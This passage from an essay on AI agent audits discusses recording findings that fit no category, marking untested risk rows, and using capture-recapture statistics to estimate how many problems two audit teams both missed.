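MITRE's guidance tells analysts who can't find a suitable CWE entry that they may have found a gap in the catalogue. MITRE invites them to make a submission and offers to help create the missing entry. It also publishes a shorter selection of CWE entries for public vulnerability databases, *Weaknesses for Simplified Mapping of Published Vulnerabilities*, which it describes as incomplete "by design".

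The agentic list has no "other" row, so auditors could record unmapped findings in a shared public register. Each entry would need a plain description of the finding, the edition of the list, and the reason the finding has no category, because only the reason "nothing fits" is good evidence of a category gap.

Kumar and colleagues show that a project can publish records that don't fit its categories without looking careless. They mark records outside OWASP's scope as such instead of leaving the field blank. They also disclose that 113 of their 487 records (23%) are listed under "other" because the way the trouble started fits none of their named groups. That share is large enough to suggest that the groups need work.

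Buyers may well ignore unmapped findings. An underwriter with forty applicants probably has a spreadsheet with ten columns, none of which fits R7. The auditor can make these findings harder to overlook by putting their number in the headline and giving each one a severity and a cost. If R7 happens 90 times a year at $500 a time, the entry can state a yearly loss of $45,000, which an underwriter can use without any category.

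The register would probably help the people who maintain lists more than it would help buyers. If ten audit firms each see one case like R8, none of them has much reason to ask for a new category, but someone who reads all ten cases together does.

Publishing an entry could also identify a client or teach someone an attack. Kumar and colleagues publish only short excerpts and no new attack code. They also planned a correction process independent of their employer, but it wasn't running when they froze the data in September 2026. A register that names companies would need such a process from the start.

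### Empty rows and fixed editions

The refund audit has no findings under Cascading Failures or Rogue Agents. Suppose the auditor ran 60 tests for Rogue Agents and saw no failures, but ran none for Cascading Failures because the shop refused access to its accounting system. A zero in both rows would hide the difference. If the rows instead read "60 runs, no failures" and "not tested", readers could infer that a Rogue Agents fault appearing in 5% of runs would probably have shown up, and that the audit has no evidence about Cascading Failures, which still need to be tested.

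Galdon Clavell and colleagues build this distinction into the Eticas method. The version of the taxonomy they used to test for leaks of personal data lists three ways a leak can occur: the model can repeat data from its current context, repeat data it memorised in training, or mix up data from different customers. Eticas has tests for the first two, and the third, which has no test, appears as "a visible empty slot rather than a silent omission".

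The current version of the taxonomy lists four mechanisms for this risk, and Eticas still tests two. The tested share has therefore fallen from 67% to 50%, although the tests haven't changed. An honest record should show this drop when people discover a new way to fail, but it makes progress in understanding the risk look like a decline in testing, which a company that sells audits may find awkward to explain to clients.

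Eticas keeps most of its severity thresholds private and publishes mechanisms only for its worked examples, so a buyer can't check for empty slots under most of its other risks. Slots also exist only for mechanisms that somebody has already named, so checking for empty ones would never have revealed R8.

Every audit should also name the edition of each list it used. Galdon Clavell and colleagues tie each audit to one version of the taxonomy and redirect retired identifiers to their replacements. The redirects keep old links working, but the identifier for leaks of personal data now leads to the widened risk, and a reader who follows it could assume that the old grade covers all of that risk. Writing "version 2.0.0" beside the grade takes seconds. Most of the work comes later, when someone who wants to compare two years has to relabel the older findings.

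### Typed links and expert time

An audit reader can judge how much credit a mapped control deserves only if the mapping states a relation, such as "subset of" or "intersects with". To add one, Scarfone and colleagues suggest that the mapper first write down who will use the mapping, why, which kinds of item it connects, in which direction, and how complete it will be. The mapper should then try the mapping on a representative sample, have other experts review it, and record a reason for every link.

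They also suggest completing a sentence for each pair, such as "X is one way of achieving Y". For R2, an auditor might write, "Checking a claimed role against the staff directory is one way of preventing unauthorised actions (B006)." Another expert can dispute that sentence more easily than two codes in neighbouring cells. The words "one way" also indicate that this check alone may not satisfy B006.

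Scarfone and colleagues concede that finer distinctions take experts longer. At five minutes a pair, one expert would need 42.5 hours to review the 510 pairs of agentic risks and AIUC-1 requirements, and a full second review would double that. The links also need revisiting as the outside frameworks change. Galdon Clavell and colleagues review their typed links by hand and treat them as tentative for this reason.

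The auditor only needs to describe the links involved in the findings, not all 510 pairs. If each of the eight findings involves three controls, describing the 24 links at ten minutes each takes four hours. Links without a type can stay in an appendix as pointers to further reading, provided nobody gets credit for them.

### Estimating what both teams missed

All these practices concern problems that somebody has found or at least named. Capture-recapture estimates how many remain unfound. Biologists catch and mark some animals, release them, and later count the marked animals in a second catch. If most of the second catch is marked, the population is probably small.

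Suppose two audit teams examine the same agent separately. Team A finds 12 problems and team B finds 10, including 6 that both teams find.

| | Team B found it | Team B missed it |
|---|---|---|
| **Team A found it** | 6 | 6 |
| **Team A missed it** | 4 | ? |

Team A found 6 of team B's 10 problems, or 60%. If it found 60% of all the problems, then its 12 imply a total of 12 / 0.6 = 20. In general,

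estimated total = *n*₁ × *n*₂ / *m* = 12 × 10 / 6 = 20

where *n*₁ and *n*₂ are the numbers each team found and *m* is the number they share. The teams have seen 12 + 10 − 6 = 16 problems, so the estimate for the missing cell is 4.

If both teams work from the same risk list and the overlap rises to 8, the estimated total falls to 12 × 10 / 8 = 15. The teams have found 14 distinct problems, two fewer than before, but the audit looks 93% complete instead of 80%.

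A shared blind spot can produce this result. Suppose the agent has 20 problems, of which 15 are on the list, and neither team looks for the other five. Two teams that independently find 12 and 10 of the 15 will have about 8 in common. The resulting estimate of 15 is right for the listed problems but leaves out the other five. Together the teams have found about 14 problems, so about six remain, though the estimate implies only one. A firm that searches again whenever it seems to have found less than 90% of the problems would stop here, with about 70% found.

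*PBR vs. checklist* (2006), an experiment on inspecting software requirements, supports the idea that a shared list increases overlap. Teams whose members read from different perspectives found more defects, with less overlap, than teams using a checklist.

Capture-recapture has a long record in this field. Ahrefors, Thelin and colleagues (2004), in *Capture-recapture in software inspections after 10 years research*, date its first use in software inspections to 1992. The simple formula depends on several assumptions:

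- **Independence:** one team's success with a problem doesn't make the other team more or less likely to find it.
- **A closed population:** no problems appear or disappear between the two searches.
- **Equal difficulty:** a team is equally likely to find any of the problems.

The last assumption is almost never true. Suppose an agent has ten easy problems, which each team has a 90% chance of finding, and ten hard ones, which each has a 10% chance of finding. Each team will find about 10 problems, with about 8.2 in common. The estimated total is then 10 × 10 / 8.2, or about 12, though there are 20. Together the teams will have found about 12, so they will think they are nearly finished, even if they worked independently and without a list.

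In *An Experimental Evaluation of Capture-Recapture in Software Inspections*, Wohlin, Runeson and Brantestam also found that capture-recapture underestimates the remaining faults because software work doesn't fully meet its assumptions. Briand, El-Emam and colleagues (2001), in *A Comprehensive Evaluation of Capture-Recapture Models for Estimating Software Defect Content*, tested several versions on real inspections of requirements documents. Most underestimated the number of defects, and all were rather inaccurate with fewer than four inspectors. The paper recommends a version that lets some defects be harder to find than others, as do most of the evaluations that Ahrefors and colleagues reviewed.

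A rough estimate may still be good enough for deciding whether to search again. El-Emam and Laitenberger (1999), in *Evaluating Capture-recapture Models with Two Inspectors*, simulated 1,000 inspections under each of 48 conditions. Chapman's small-sample correction was the best method for two inspectors, and it led to better decisions than the usual practice of never inspecting again. In one of their examples, inspectors find 20 of 30 defects, but the method estimates a total of 24. A firm that requires inspectors to find at least 57% of defects would accept the document either way, because they found 67% of the true total and 83% of the estimated total.

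Chapman's version adds 1 to each number and subtracts 1 at the end, which also avoids dividing by zero when the teams share nothing:

(13 × 11) / 7 − 1 = 19.4

*What Prediction Markets Can See* (2026) uses this version to estimate how many relevant markets two automated searches had missed, and gives the formula for its margin of error. For the two audit teams, the formula gives a 95% range of roughly 14 to 25. The teams have already seen 16 problems, so the useful range is 16 to 25. Reporting "about 20" without that range overstates the estimate's precision.

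The assumption of a closed population can also fail for agents. If the developer switches models between the two audits, the teams are examining different agents. *Vulnerability Forecasting* (2020) notes that the estimate may also have little value for ordinary software if developers change the code quickly. Both teams should test the same frozen version, and the developer has to leave the first team's findings unfixed in that version until the second team finishes. If the first team finds a serious fault, the developer should repair the live agent at once and have the second team test an unrepaired copy.

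Giving the teams different perspectives helps them find more problems but makes the estimate too high. If team A looks only for attacks and team B only for accounting errors, they might find 2 of the same problems, and the formula would give 12 × 10 / 2 = 60 problems in total. An audit firm can divide the search between its teams or use their overlap to estimate what remains, but it can't do both in the same hours.

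Matching the two teams' findings also requires plain descriptions. R1 and R3 are different problems, but someone comparing only labels could count them as a match because both are labeled ASI01. That would raise the overlap and lower the estimate.

Reviewers can use records of ordinary use to estimate the chance that a user meets an undiscovered everyday defect. *An Upper Bound on the Probability* (2026) divides the number of defects that appeared exactly once by the number of users observed, which slightly overestimates that chance on average. In simulations with 25 users, the estimate averaged 29.3% and the true figure 27.7%. If reviewers read 200 randomly chosen refund cases and find six problems that each appear only once, the chance that the next case contains an unknown problem is about 3%. Attackers choose rare cases on purpose, so reviewers can learn little about attacks from this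 estimate.

A second team roughly doubles the cost of testing, but it can find new problems as well as help produce an estimate. In the first example, team B found four problems that team A had missed. Even so, software companies have seldom paid for a second team. El-Emam and Laitenberger cite a survey at Hewlett-Packard in which over half of the respondents had never inspected anything a second time.
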